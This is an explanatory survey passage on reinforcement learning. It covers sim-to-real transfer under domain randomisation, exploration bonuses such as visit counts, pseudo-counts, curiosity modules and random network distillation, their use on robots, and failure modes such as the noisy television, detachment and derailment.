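Without separation, π̂ explores optimistically. It acts as if it were in the remaining candidate with the highest achievable reward per step, and drops that candidate once the observed transitions differ too much from the candidate's predictions. Until then, the agent earns roughly that reward, so it loses little by continuing. This version of π̂ loses at most about D√(MH log(MH)), and multiplying by M gives the second bound in the table.

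Mutti and Tamar (2024), in *Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that has many episodes in the real environment and can change its policy between them. They proved that if separation is all the agent can rely on, its loss must grow at least in proportion to the number of environments. Identifying the environment first is then close to the best strategy. Identification takes far fewer rounds when one test can rule out many candidates. With 1,024 environments, eliminating them one at a time takes 1,023 rounds, but tests that halve the list each time need only ten. They also give the example of lighting a torch before choosing a direction when exploring unknown terrain in the dark.

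### Two one-way doors

Comparing a policy with an explorer is useful only if the explorer can recover from mistakes it makes while exploring. Suppose an agent has 100 steps and faces two doors that look the same. Behind one door it earns 1 at every step, and behind the other it earns nothing. The good door is on the left in half of the simulated environments. Neither door opens from the inside, so an agent that enters the wrong one is stuck there.

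Going through a door takes one step, so an agent that knew which door was good would earn 99. An agent that goes left with probability q earns 99q on average when the good door is on the left, and 99(1 − q) when it is on the right. The average of the two is 49.5 for every q. Memory doesn't help, because the agent learns which door was good too late to use the information.

Now let the agent come back. Suppose that noticing the mistake, returning and going through the other door takes ten steps. An agent that picks its first door at random loses ten steps half the time, so its average loss is five. The difference grows with the length of the episode:

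| Steps in the episode | Average loss, one-way doors | Average loss, ten steps to correct a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49.5 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 499.5 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 4,999.5 | 5 |

This is a small version of the proof in Chen and colleagues' appendix. In their proof, M actions each lead to a different dead end, and only one dead end gives a reward. The agent needs two steps to reach the reward, so over 100 steps it can collect at most 98. It averages 49 when M is 2 and 9.8 when M is 10.

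They consider a limited diameter natural for robots, since an arm can usually move back to where it was. That is reasonable for an arm sliding a peg across a plate, but a hand that drops its block may be unable to pick it up again. The combination lock also fails the condition, because the agent cannot undo a wrong action. If the solution to a 20-step lock changed at random between episodes, no policy could open it more than about once in a million attempts on average.

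### Rare environments and continuous ranges

Averages cause another problem when the real environment is unusual. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that chooses between two actions at every step. The first always earns 0.5, while the second earns less than 0.25 in every environment except one, where it earns 1. They use 405 environments for episodes of 100 steps.

Trying the second action once lowers the return by more than 0.25 in each of 404 environments, or by more than 101 in total. In the one remaining environment, the action can gain at most 0.5 per step, or 50 over the whole episode. The policy with the best average return therefore never tries it. If the real environment is the remaining one, that policy earns 50 when it could have earned 100, even though trying the action once would have shown which environment it was in and lost very little return.

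Most simulators draw friction or damping from a continuous range, so the number of possible environments is infinite and the chance of drawing the real one exactly is zero. Chen and colleagues handle this with a smoothness condition. Near the real environment, the return of π_DR must change by at most L times the distance between two environments. The gap is then at most

C / ν(ε) + Lε

where ν(ε) is the probability of drawing an environment within distance ε of the real one. C, the explorer's loss, again grows roughly with √H, but now also depends on a measure of how varied the simulators are.

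The condition is plausible for a small change in friction, but less so for a peg slightly too wide for its hole, where the return can fall to zero. The probability ν(ε) can also be tiny. If ten independent parameters must each fall within a particular tenth of their range, only one draw in ten billion qualifies. The puck simulator had 95 parameters, yet the policy trained in it worked on the real arm. This suggests the bound is far too pessimistic for such tasks, perhaps because many parameters hardly affect the return.

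### What memory can do in linear control

Chen and colleagues also assume a finite number of actions, whereas a robot's commands usually vary continuously. According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), all known bounds on the gap under domain randomisation need a finite set of actions. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) extends the comparison with an explorer to continuous linear systems, but for adversarial training instead of plain randomisation.

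Other work on linear systems asks what kind of policy can cope with all the simulated environments at once. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give an example small enough to check by hand. The state is a single number, x, and the controller has to keep it from growing without limit. At each step,

x_{t+1} = a x_t + u_t

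where u is the action and a is either 1.1 or −1.1. Without control, x grows by 10% a step, and in the second system it also changes sign every time.

A memoryless linear controller sets u_t = k x_t, which changes the multiplier from a to a + k. For x to shrink, a + k must lie between −1 and 1. This requires k to be between −2.1 and −0.1 in the first system and between 0.1 and 2.1 in the second. These ranges don't overlap, so training cannot produce a memoryless linear controller that stabilises both systems.

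One step of memory solves the problem. The controller u_t = −0.21 x_{t−1} uses only the previous state. If x starts at 1, it goes to 1.1, 1.0, 0.87 and 0.75 in the first system, and to −1.1, 1.0, −0.87 and 0.75 in the second, then decays towards zero in both. Two uncontrolled steps multiply x by a², which is 1.21 whether a is positive or negative, so in either system the controller should push in the direction opposite to the previous state.

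Unlike the explorer in Chen and colleagues' proof, this controller never identifies which system it is in, so memory can evidently help without identification. But a second example from Fujinami and colleagues seems to require identification. The agent doesn't know whether a positive action will push x up or down, and no linear controller can stabilise both versions, even with memory. A nonlinear policy could explore during deployment in a very simple way, by pushing x, seeing which way it moves and choosing its later actions accordingly.

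No algorithm can always determine in advance how much memory a controller needs for three or more linear systems. Fujinami and colleagues therefore lengthen the memory whenever training stalls. On ten simulated pendulums with different masses and lengths, the control cost began to fall substantially only once the controller could use the last five states.

### Is the real environment in the set?

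Every bound in the table assumes that one of the simulated environments is the real one. Wider ranges make this more likely, but they also weaken the bounds, because the simulator then draws the real environment, or one close to it, less often.

Data from the real robot can ease this trade-off. The factor M in the proof is one divided by the probability of drawing the real environment, so if the simulator drew it half the time, the factor would be 2, regardless of how many other environments were in the set. Fickinger and colleagues analyse a way to raise this probability by choosing the distribution that makes recorded real transitions most likely. They prove that, with enough data, the distribution concentrates around the robot's true parameters.

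The proof holds only if the simulator can represent the robot and the data reveal its parameters. If the robot's feet never slipped during recording, for example, many friction values may fit the data equally well, and the method can only narrow the possibilities to those values. If no simulated parameters match the real robot, the method settles on the ones that fit best, which may still be wrong in ways that matter.

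A policy trained under randomisation can fail even when the real environment is very close to the set of simulators. *SPiDR* (2025) gives an example with a safety limit, in which every simulator can be arbitrarily close to the real environment. The best policy under randomisation takes the action that earns the most reward, but this action exceeds the limit in the real environment. A tiny error in the physics can be enough to violate a strict limit even if it barely changes the return.

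### Does training find the best policy?

Assuming that training returns π_DR leaves exploration during training out of the problem. Mutti and Tamar explicitly make a similar assumption, that their agent has had unlimited training time and knows every simulated environment perfectly.

Finding π_DR can be extremely hard. *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (Fan Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) restates an earlier result that the number of training episodes needed can grow exponentially with the number of environments. With A actions and M environments, it can be on the order of A^(M−1). Two actions and 21 environments give 2²⁰, the same number as for the 20-step lock. The proof uses a set of environments that works much like a lock.

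Computing π_DR is "PSPACE-hard" even if we know the exact physics of every environment. This means it is at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Nobody knows a fast general method for such problems.

Fan Chen and colleagues show that the number of episodes needed for learning need not grow exponentially if every action in every state helps to tell the environments apart and each episode is longer than roughly log(M/ε)/δ² steps. Here M is the number of environments, ε is the acceptable loss as a fraction of the maximum return, and δ is half the sum defined earlier. With 100 environments, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the threshold is about 920 steps, ignoring constants. By then, the agent can identify its environment whatever actions it has taken. This condition is much stricter than requiring one revealing test per pair of environments.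 Two kitchens with the pots in different cabinets don't meet it, because they look identical until the robot opens one of those cabinets.

In linear control, ordinary training provably finds the best policy under some conditions. Fujinami and colleagues show that repeated small improvements lead to the controller with the best average performance on the sampled systems, if those systems are similar enough and the starting controller already stabilises all of them at no more than eight times the lowest possible cost. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (Nguyen-Le and Matni, 2026) proves that training also reaches the best controller when it draws new systems at every update, given suitable settings. In the paper's comparison, drawing new systems produced better controllers than reusing a fixed set.

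Those proofs rely on a cost that changes whenever the controller gets slightly better or worse. The 20-step lock gives the agent no such signal before its first success. If only the friction varies between episodes, the policy with the best average return opens the lock every time, so π_DR has no gap. But a training run that never reaches the reward won't return π_DR, and the policy it does return could earn no reward.

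## How do exploration bonuses work, and what have they done for robots?

An exploration bonus gives the agent something to learn from before its first success. Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023), in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, write the reward used in training as

r̄(s, a) = r(s, a) + α b(s, a)

Here r is the task reward for taking action a in state s, b is the bonus, and α is a weight the user chooses. On the 20-step lock, r is zero until the first success, so until then the agent can learn only from b. The bonus should be large in unfamiliar states and shrink as they become familiar. The main methods differ in how they measure familiarity.

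### Counting visits

In a small environment, the computer can simply count. If N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s, the standard bonus is

b(s) = 1/√N(s)

A bonus of 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to a state, falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.1 on the hundredth and 0.01 on the ten-thousandth. A *global bonus* counts visits across all of training, while an *episodic bonus* restarts the count in every episode.

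Strehl and Littman analysed a close relative of this bonus in 2008, with a separate count for each action in each state. The bonus uses a square root because the error in an average of N samples shrinks as 1/√N. It is therefore largest where the agent knows least about the rewards and transitions. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, note that Strehl and Littman's method comes with a bound on how far the agent falls short of the best policy. A bonus that shrinks as fast as 1/N can't guarantee near-optimal behaviour, because the agent explores too little.

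The combination lock shows why counting helps. After 100 episodes of random play on the 20-step lock, the agent has passed the first position about 50 times and the fifth about three times. Reaching the second position again would earn a bonus of about 0.14, reaching the sixth nearly 0.6, and reaching any position for the first time 1. The return adds up the bonuses from the whole episode, so training favours the sequence of choices that leads deep into the lock. The agent can then extend its reach a little at a time instead of needing 20 lucky choices in a row.

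Exact counts stop working when states rarely repeat. Dividing the angle and speed of each joint in a seven-jointed arm into ten intervals gives 10¹⁴ combinations. The peg experiment's 12,288 parallel worlds, running at real-time speed, would need more than five years to visit each combination once. With finer intervals or camera images, almost every state is new, so the bonus is about the same everywhere and does not guide the agent.

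One remedy is to count groups of similar states. *Think on your feet* (2025), which trains human-like gaits, uses a neural network to turn each continuous state into a binary string. States with the same string share a count, so the robot earns a larger bonus for trying joint positions unlike those it has already used.

### Pseudo-counts

Bellemare and colleagues found a way to derive a count without counting whole images. They used a *density model*, which assigns a probability to each video-game frame based on the frames it has already processed. The model assigns frame x a probability ρ, trains on x once, and then assigns it a new probability, ρ′.

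If the model had been counting, with N̂ sightings of x among n̂ frames, the two probabilities would be

ρ = N̂ / n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1)

Solving these equations gives the *pseudo-count*:

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

For example, if a frame's probability rises from 0.010 to 0.012, its pseudo-count is about 4.9. The pseudo-count can be this high even if the exact frame has never appeared before, because the model has processed similar frames. For a frame unlike any earlier one, ρ is close to zero and much smaller than ρ′, so the pseudo-count is close to zero.

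The bonus in their experiments was 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), where N̂ is the pseudo-count. The 0.01 keeps the bonus finite when N̂ is zero, so a completely new frame gets a bonus of 0.5. The bonus falls to about 0.05 when N̂ is 1 and to 0.005 when it is 100.

The first test of pseudo-counts used Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time and then grew roughly in proportion to the number of crossings, even though the cars were in different places each time. It was only a fraction of the true count, but it correctly stayed below the pseudo-count for the starting position, which the chicken occupied far more often.

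The best-known test was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player collects keys and treasure in rooms full of traps. The first level has 24 rooms, and rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even with perfect play. Most earlier agents averaged close to zero points. Within 50 million frames, the agent with the pseudo-count bonus learned to get through 15 rooms, and one run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames.

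### Paying for prediction errors

Another way to detect unfamiliar situations is to train a model to predict what happens next. The predictions tend to be poor where the agent has little experience, so the size of the error can serve as the bonus. But some things remain unpredictable however often the agent sees them. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze, which an agent rewarded for errors in predicting every pixel could watch forever.

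Their *intrinsic curiosity module* tries to ignore whatever has nothing to do with the agent. A network φ first compresses each image into 288 numbers, called features. Two other networks then use these features:

- The *inverse model* receives φ(s_t) and φ(s_{t+1}), the features before and after an action, and guesses which action the agent took.
- The *forward model* receives φ(s_t) and the action a_t, and predicts the next features, φ̂(s_{t+1}).

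The bonus is the forward model's error, with η setting its scale:

b = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_{t+1})‖²

Moving leaves don't help the inverse model predict the action, so training does not push φ to represent them. The networks train together by minimising (1 − β)L_I + βL_F, where L_I and L_F are the errors of the inverse and forward models. Pathak and colleagues set β to 0.2, which gives the inverse model's error four times the weight of the forward model's. The policy trains on the task reward plus the bonus.

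The module's test environment was a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, where the only reward was 1 for finding a vest. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest by the shortest route, it learned the task in every run with a bonus and in none without one. From 350 steps away, it succeeded in 66% of runs with the module and in none with a bonus based on predicting pixels. These percentages come from only three runs per method. With the module, the agent still got a perfect score from 270 steps away when white noise covered 40% of the image, but it struggled with the pixel-based bonus.

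### Predicting a random network

A forward model can still make errors that never go away, because the next state may depend partly on chance. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) avoid this in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* by having the model predict a deterministic function of the current observation.

*Random network distillation*, or RND, uses two neural networks. The *target* network f has random weights that never change. It turns each observation x into a list of numbers that have no particular meaning. The *predictor* network f̂ trains to produce the same numbers. The bonus is the squared difference between them:

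b(x) = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The predictor is usually accurate on observations like those it has trained on and inaccurate on others. In the main Atari experiments, training repeated four steps:

1. The policy plays 128 copies of the game in parallel, for 128 steps each.
2. The two networks process every observation, and the difference between their outputs gives the bonus.
3. The training algorithm updates the policy using the game reward and the bonus.
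4. The predictor trains on observations from the same batch, which lowers the bonus for similar observations in future.

After 30,000 rounds, the agent had processed 1.97 billion frames.

A predictor could in principle learn to copy the target everywhere, so that even new states would get no bonus. Burda and colleagues tested for this by training a predictor on many images of handwritten zeros and a varying number of images of another digit. Its error on new images of that other digit was high when it had seen few examples and fell as the number grew, as a novelty measure should.

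The target's weights can't adapt to the scale of its inputs, so the method rescales each input using its running average and spread. The method also keeps counting future bonuses after the agent dies. If the bonus return ended at death, the agent might avoid a risky jump into an unexplored room, even though a failed jump only restarts the game. The return from game rewards still ends at death, so that the agent can't build up reward by repeatedly collecting an easy one near the start and dying.

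With this bonus and no game reward, the agent consistently found more than half of the rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge*. With both the bonus and the game reward, it averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human. In one run, the agent visited all 24 rooms, finished the first level once and reached 17,500 points. On *Pitfall!*, another hard-exploration game, it never found a positive reward with or without the bonus.

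### What has surpassed the early Atari results

These scores are now out of date. By 2023, general-purpose agents scored about 11,000 on Montezuma's Revenge, according to *An Overview of Environmental Features that Impact Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Catacora Ocana, Capobianco and Nardi, 2023). The best machine-learning method, Go-Explore, returns to states it has already reached and explores from there. It reached about 40,000 without prior knowledge of the game, compared with the human record of 1.3 million.

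The rise from 6,600 to 8,152 and beyond is also weak evidence that the bonuses improved, because the experiments used different learning algorithms and very different amounts of training. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) tested several bonuses with the same, stronger learning algorithm. The old pseudo-count matched the newer bonuses, reaching 5,000 points within 200 million frames. Every method beat its originally published score, mostly because of the better algorithm. However, the comparison left out some techniques that Burda and colleagues had found critical to their result.

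*Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also found that different bonuses performed similarly on the standard game. But when the researchers made the game more random, by raising the chance that it repeated the agent's previous action, the paper's count-based bonus did better than RND.

### A robot that opens doors

Exploration bonuses are easier to target for a simulated robot than for an Atari agent, because the simulator gives the exact position of everything and an engineer can choose which quantities earn the bonus. Schwarke, Klemm and colleagues (2023) did this in *Curiosity-Driven Learning of Joint Locomotion and Manipulation Tasks*, and they describe their work as the first successful application of RND to a real robot task.

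Their robot has four legs with wheels at the ends. It balances on the back two wheels and uses its front legs as arms. One task was to open a door with a lever handle. The task reward was 1 at each step while the door stood between about 86 and 120 degrees open, and zero otherwise. The robot also got small rewards for standing upright and moving smoothly, but these did not depend on the door.

They gave the RND networks only five numbers, which they called the *curiosity state*: the angles and turning speeds of the hinge and the handle, and the distance from the robot's camera to the handle. For a second task, moving a package from a table to a bin, the curiosity state contained the package's velocity and its distances from the bin and the camera.

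The table gives the number of training runs, out of ten, in which the robot learned each task in simulation. A run counts if the final policy succeeded in more than a quarter of its attempts.

| Reward used in training | Push door | Pull door | Package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward, no bonus | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RND bonus on everything the policy observes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Extra rewards designed by hand, no bonus | 10 | 0 | 0 |
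| RND bonus on the curiosity state, weight 100 | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| RND bonus on the curiosity state, weight 200 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| RND bonus on the curiosity state, weight 300 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Without an exploration bonus, the robot learned to stand still. With one, it learned to stand and then began to move the handle, because new handle angles earned a bonus. This sometimes unlocked the door, which the robot then pushed open a little. Eventually it opened the door far enough to earn the task reward, and further training improved the movement.

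The choice of features mattered, since ordinary RND failed in all 30 runs. Schwarke and colleagues suggest that the full set of observations, which included the robot's joint angles and speed, gave it too much to explore. Those observations also left out the handle angle, which the real robot can't easily measure. The bonus can still use that angle, because only the simulator has to calculate the bonus.

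Choosing the features also guides the robot. An engineer who picks the handle angle already knows that the handle is important, and rewarding new distances to the handle encourages the robot to approach it. This is still much less guidance than a reward for each stage of the movement. The hand-designed rewards did very well on the push door but failed on the two harder tasks, although a more careful design might have worked.

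Schwarke and colleagues combined the bonus with domain randomisation. Their simulator varied the friction, the robot's mass and starting pose, the package's mass, and the stiffness and damping of the door. They ran the policies on the real robot without further training. It opened a push door more than 15 times in a row and moved the package more than five times in a row. They didn't try the pull door because the real robot lacked the necessary hooks.

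The simulated runs give good evidence that the bonus made learning possible. The real trials can't show how much the randomisation contributed, because they didn't include a policy trained without it. All the door trials took place in one laboratory, with visual markers on the door and its frame to help the robot locate the handle.

### Pushing a box

In *CAIMAN*, Yuan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a four-legged robot to push a box to a target, sometimes around walls. The robot earned the sparse task reward only when the box was within 10 centimetres of the target. One policy chose the robot's velocity five times a second, and another, trained beforehand, turned those choices into leg movements.

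Their bonus rewards influence over the box and doesn't measure novelty. In each state s, the program samples 64 possible actions and predicts where the box would go after each. The bonus measures how much these predictions differ:

b(s) = (1/64) Σ_i D_KL( P(box′ | s, a_i) ‖ P̄(box′ | s) )

P(box′ | s, a_i) is the predicted distribution of the box's next position after action a_i, and P̄ is the average of the 64 distributions. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The bonus is zero when the robot is across the room, because no action would move the box, and positive when the robot is next to the box, because the robot's next action affects where the box goes.

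The predictions start from a simple rule that the box moves with the robot if the robot is close and heading towards it. A neural network learns to correct this rule for friction and collisions. The robot made little progress on the tasks with walls when the researchers left out either the rule or the network.

Yuan and colleagues also tried RND. When they computed the bonus from the full state, the robot wandered about and learned nothing useful, even without walls. When they computed it from only the box's position, the robot learned all three tasks, though its final success rate with walls was lower than with the influence bonus. A reward for staying near the box worked without walls but failed with them. Without walls, rewarding the robot for bringing the box closer to the target made the methods learn about equally fast, so an exploration bonus wasn't necessary there.

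For the policies that ran on hardware, the simulator varied the box's mass from 3.5 to 7.5 kilograms, its friction coefficient from 0.5 to 1.5, and the starting positions slightly. The real robot then pushed a 5.5-kilogram box without fine-tuning, both in the open and around a wall. An external motion-capture system tracked the robot and the box. Yuan and colleagues call the transfer successful but don't give a success rate, so the hardware evidence is weaker than for the door.

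### Bonuses for walking

Bonuses can also help when rewards aren't sparse. In *Learning Bipedal Locomotion on Gear-Driven Humanoid Robot Using Foot-Mounted IMUs* (2025), the *privileged teacher*, a policy trained with simulator information that the deployed policy won't have, barely lifted the humanoid's feet even though it was rewarded for lifting them. The researchers attribute this to excessive avoidance of falls. Shuffling is a reasonably safe way to walk, and a policy that has learned to shuffle may score worse for a while when it tries anything else.

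The added RND bonus is based on the positions of the two feet and a scan of the terrain height. It rewards the robot for placing its feet in new positions on each kind of ground, so a foot position that is familiar on flat ground may still earn a bonus on a step.

Choosing the features by hand has since become a standard option. *RSL-RL* (Schwarke, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source training library that works with several widely used robot simulators. The library's version of RND calculates the bonus from a chosen part of the state, so exploration can concentrate on a door or an object. The library can also train a second policy that can run on the robot, by having it imitate a privileged teacher that learned with the bonus.

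### What is left of the bonus after training

The policy receives the bonus only during training, so the engineer can discard the RND networks before deployment. An RND bonus normally fades as the predictor improves. In the door experiment it fell to a low level but never disappeared. Schwarke and colleagues got it to decline better by omitting a step of the Atari method. That step divides the bonus by its own typical variation, which made a small bonus large again late in training. If the bonus's weight is too high, the agent may reach the task reward and still largely ignore it in favour of the bonus. Schwarke and colleagues suggest reducing the weight on a schedule if this happens. The influence bonus for box-pushing is less likely to fade, because a robot standing beside a familiar box can still affect where the box goes.

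The policy can keep habits it learned from the bonus. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* with no reward except the bonus, then ran it unchanged on two other levels. It travelled an average distance of 319 game units on the third level, which is set in daylight like the first, but only 32 on the second, which is dark. The agent had learned to keep moving through places that looked familiar, and this habit helped little when the scenery changed.

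The door-opening robot did learn to gather one kind of information during deployment, the handle's position, probably because its simulated camera had a limited view. In training, the policy lost its reading of that position whenever the marker left the camera's view. Keeping the marker in view could make opening the door more reliable, so the task reward itself favoured doing so. Schwarke and colleagues left this camera limit out of the package task because the robot had leaned over the bin to keep the package in view and fallen.

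## Why do exploration bonuses stall even when the environment never changes?

The RND agent that did well on *Montezuma's Revenge* never found a positive reward on *Pitfall!*, even though that game's map is the same in every episode. Researchers have traced such failures to several causes, including random noise, a cause known since 1991.

### The noisy television

Suppose a maze contains a television whose screen turns black (0) or white (1) at random, each half the time. A forward model that minimises its squared error will learn to predict 0.5. It will be wrong by 0.5 every time, so its squared error stays at 0.25 however long it trains. Its errors in a new corridor may start out larger, but they shrink towards zero as it learns what the corridor looks like. After that, if the bonus equals the squared error, an agent that watches the television for 100 steps earns a total bonus of 25,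 while an agent that walks around the maze earns almost nothing.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) built a nine-room maze where the only task reward was 1 for reaching the goal in the room farthest from the start. The agent never reached the goal without a bonus, but it typically learned to reach it every time when given a bonus for prediction errors. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still reached the goal consistently after long enough training.

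They had to build the television because they hadn't noticed the problem in their games, but it soon appeared in *Montezuma's Revenge*. While testing RND, Burda and colleagues also tried a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation, and the agent ended up going back and forth between two rooms. Their version of the game sometimes repeated the previous action instead of carrying out the new one, so near a doorway the model couldn't predict which room would come next. This agent averaged 400 points, compared with 2,497 for the agent with no bonus.

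This can happen even when the environment isn't truly random, because errors may also never shrink if the model is too simple or the sensors miss part of the state.

### Bonuses that ignore noise

One response is to make the predictions in features that leave out the noise. The intrinsic curiosity module can ignore leaves in a breeze this way, but in the maze the agent's own actions can change the television's channel. A new picture is evidence that the agent changed the channel, so representing the screen helps the inverse model, which predicts the agent's action. The television slowed down agents with these features, among others. *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2020) trains its features to be as similar as possible for neighbouring frames. The features of random pictures should then converge to their average, which is easy to predict.

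RND makes the prediction target deterministic, but a television can still show an endless stream of new pictures, and the predictor may be inaccurate on each of them. A count bonus shrinks as 1/√N, but *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out that the RND bonus has no well-defined rate of decay, because it depends on how the network learns.

*Ensemble disagreement* trains several forward models and uses the variance of their predictions as the bonus. In an unfamiliar corridor, the models have little data, so their predictions tend to differ. In front of the black-and-white television, they all learn to predict 0.5, so the variance falls to zero even though every prediction is still wrong. Training several models takes more compute than training one.

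Another method estimates the noise and subtracts it. In *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), a network predicts both the outcome and how much it will vary. For the television, the expected error and the predicted variance are both 0.25, so they cancel.

A *learning-progress bonus* rewards improvement in the model's predictions. The idea dates from the early 1990s, but Burda and colleagues considered such methods too expensive to scale up easily. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, propose a cheaper version:

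b = E[log error before the latest model update] − log error after it

If the model's error in a new corridor falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the bonus is log 4, or about 1.4. In front of the television, the error stays at 0.25, so the bonus is zero. The method trains a second network to predict what the old model's error would have been, so it doesn't need to keep the old model.

Hou and colleagues compared their bonus with others on a simple control task in which a car moves along a hilly track. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and counted how many each agent visited over five runs. In a noisy version of the task, an extra action froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers.

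| Bonus | Regions visited, no noise | Regions visited, noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error in inverse-model features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Noise reduced the performance of learning progress the least, but its six-point lead over ensemble disagreement is small compared with the spread of about 15 points in its own results. Ensemble disagreement did better without noise. Part of each drop may also come from wasted moves rather than distraction, because the noisy action stops the car.

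The learning-progress bonus also did well in a three-room maze with 2,176 states. It reached the most states of any method compared, both when one wall showed flickering pixels (1,434) and when standing idle replaced the agent's view with a random photograph (1,340). Without this noise, an episodic bonus did better.

On Atari, adding random pictures lowered the new bonus's score by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and raised it by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. One rival lost its entire score in Space Invaders. These games are a good test of resistance to noise, but they reveal little about finding rare rewards, because Bellemare and colleagues had classed the first two as easy to explore and Ms. Pac-Man gives frequent rewards. *Montezuma's Revenge* is a better test of that. The new bonus needed no more than 20 million steps to begin scoring well there, compared with 50 million for RND.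 All these results come from the method's inventors, so they are weaker evidence than an independent comparison would be.

In a simulator, an engineer can often avoid the problem by leaving the television out of the features used to compute the bonus. Schwarke and colleagues did something similar when they based the door robot's bonus on five chosen numbers.

### Two corridors

An agent can also stall in an environment without noise. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) uses the term *detachment* for when an agent loses track of a place from which there is still more to explore. The paper illustrates this with two mazes, but two corridors are enough to show it.

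Suppose the agent starts each episode by entering either a west or an east corridor. In every cell, one of two actions leads to the next cell and the other ends the episode. The west corridor has 20 cells, with the task reward in the last one. The east corridor has 10 cells and no task reward. The bonus for a visit is 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to that cell so far, including the current one.

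The agent explores the west first. It has visited each of the first nine cells 399 times and has just reached the tenth for the first time. Then, by chance, it starts to go east, and keeps going there until it has visited every east cell 399 times. The table shows what the agent would earn from its next visit to each cell.

| | West 1–9, each | West 10 | West 11 | East 1–10, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
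| Before the agent turns east | 0.05 | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| After it has explored the east | 0.05 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.05 |

Turning east is attractive at first because each new cell there earns a bonus of 1, starting with the first step, whereas the agent must pass nine familiar cells to reach anything new in the west. By the end, a trip through the whole east corridor earns only 0.5, while a trip to the eleventh west cell would earn 9 × 0.05 + 0.71 + 1, or about 2.16.

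The bonus in the west is still there, and an agent that remembered the route would go back for it. But the agent's neural network has been training on the east corridor and may have lost the correct choices for the west, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. If the agent now chooses at random, it reaches the eleventh west cell about once in 2,048 episodes. The first time, a bonus of 1 for each new cell guided it, but now it gets 0.05 for each of the first nine, and that amount shrinks a little with every visit.

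*An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) attributes detachment to a distant bonus combined with forgetting. A program that stored every count and every transition could calculate the way back, so detachment doesn't contradict the guarantees for count-based exploration in small environments.

If the bonus grew back over time, the agent would have a reason to explore the west again, but it could then drift east again and repeat the cycle. Training on stored experience could stop the agent forgetting, but the store would have to be large enough to keep experience of the west corridor until the agent needed it. Ecoffet and colleagues instead proposed Go-Explore, an algorithm that records the places it has reached and how to return to them.

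Their case for detachment is mostly reasoning about how these algorithms work. Go-Explore's success is consistent with it, but the algorithm changes several things at once, so the results don't show that addressing detachment caused the improvement.

### Random actions on the way back

An agent with an exploration bonus still relies on random variation in its actions to discover new states. The bonus then encourages it to return to those states, but the random variation continues on the way back and can prevent the agent from reaching them. Ecoffet and colleagues call this *derailment*.

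Suppose each action is random with probability ε, and a single random action spoils the route. The agent then completes an n-step route with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ.

| Chance that an action is random | Completes 100 steps | Completes 500 steps | Random actions in the next 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | practically never | 10 |
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% | 1 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 0.1 |

The agent needs to take few random actions to get back to the distant state, but many to explore once it arrives. Starting with a high ε and lowering it during training doesn't solve this, because the agent can't reach the state reliably until ε is low, and by then it explores very little.

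An agent would do better to act predictably in familiar states and randomly in new ones. A policy that chooses its actions by probability could in principle learn this by being less certain in new states, but neural networks are often overconfident about unfamiliar inputs (Ecoffet, Huizinga et al., 2020, *First return, then explore*). A common remedy is to add a reward for varied actions, but this reward applies equally along the whole route, including the familiar part.

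They also looked for derailment in a simulated robot task. An arm had to pick up an object and put it on the correct one of four shelves, two of which were behind latched doors. It received a reward only when the object was on the right shelf. A standard learning algorithm without a bonus found no reward in a billion frames. An agent with a count-based bonus also found none, even though its counts used features the researchers had chosen for the task.

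The visit counts show where the agent with the bonus got stuck. In all 20 runs, it touched the object and at least once had both sides of the gripper around it. But in 18 runs, it reached this grasping position less than about a tenth as often as it touched the object. In one of the other two runs, it never lifted the object, and in the other, it lifted the object less than a tenth as often as it grasped it. The grasping states often had some of the lowest counts and so some of the highest bonuses, but the agent rarely managed to return to them.

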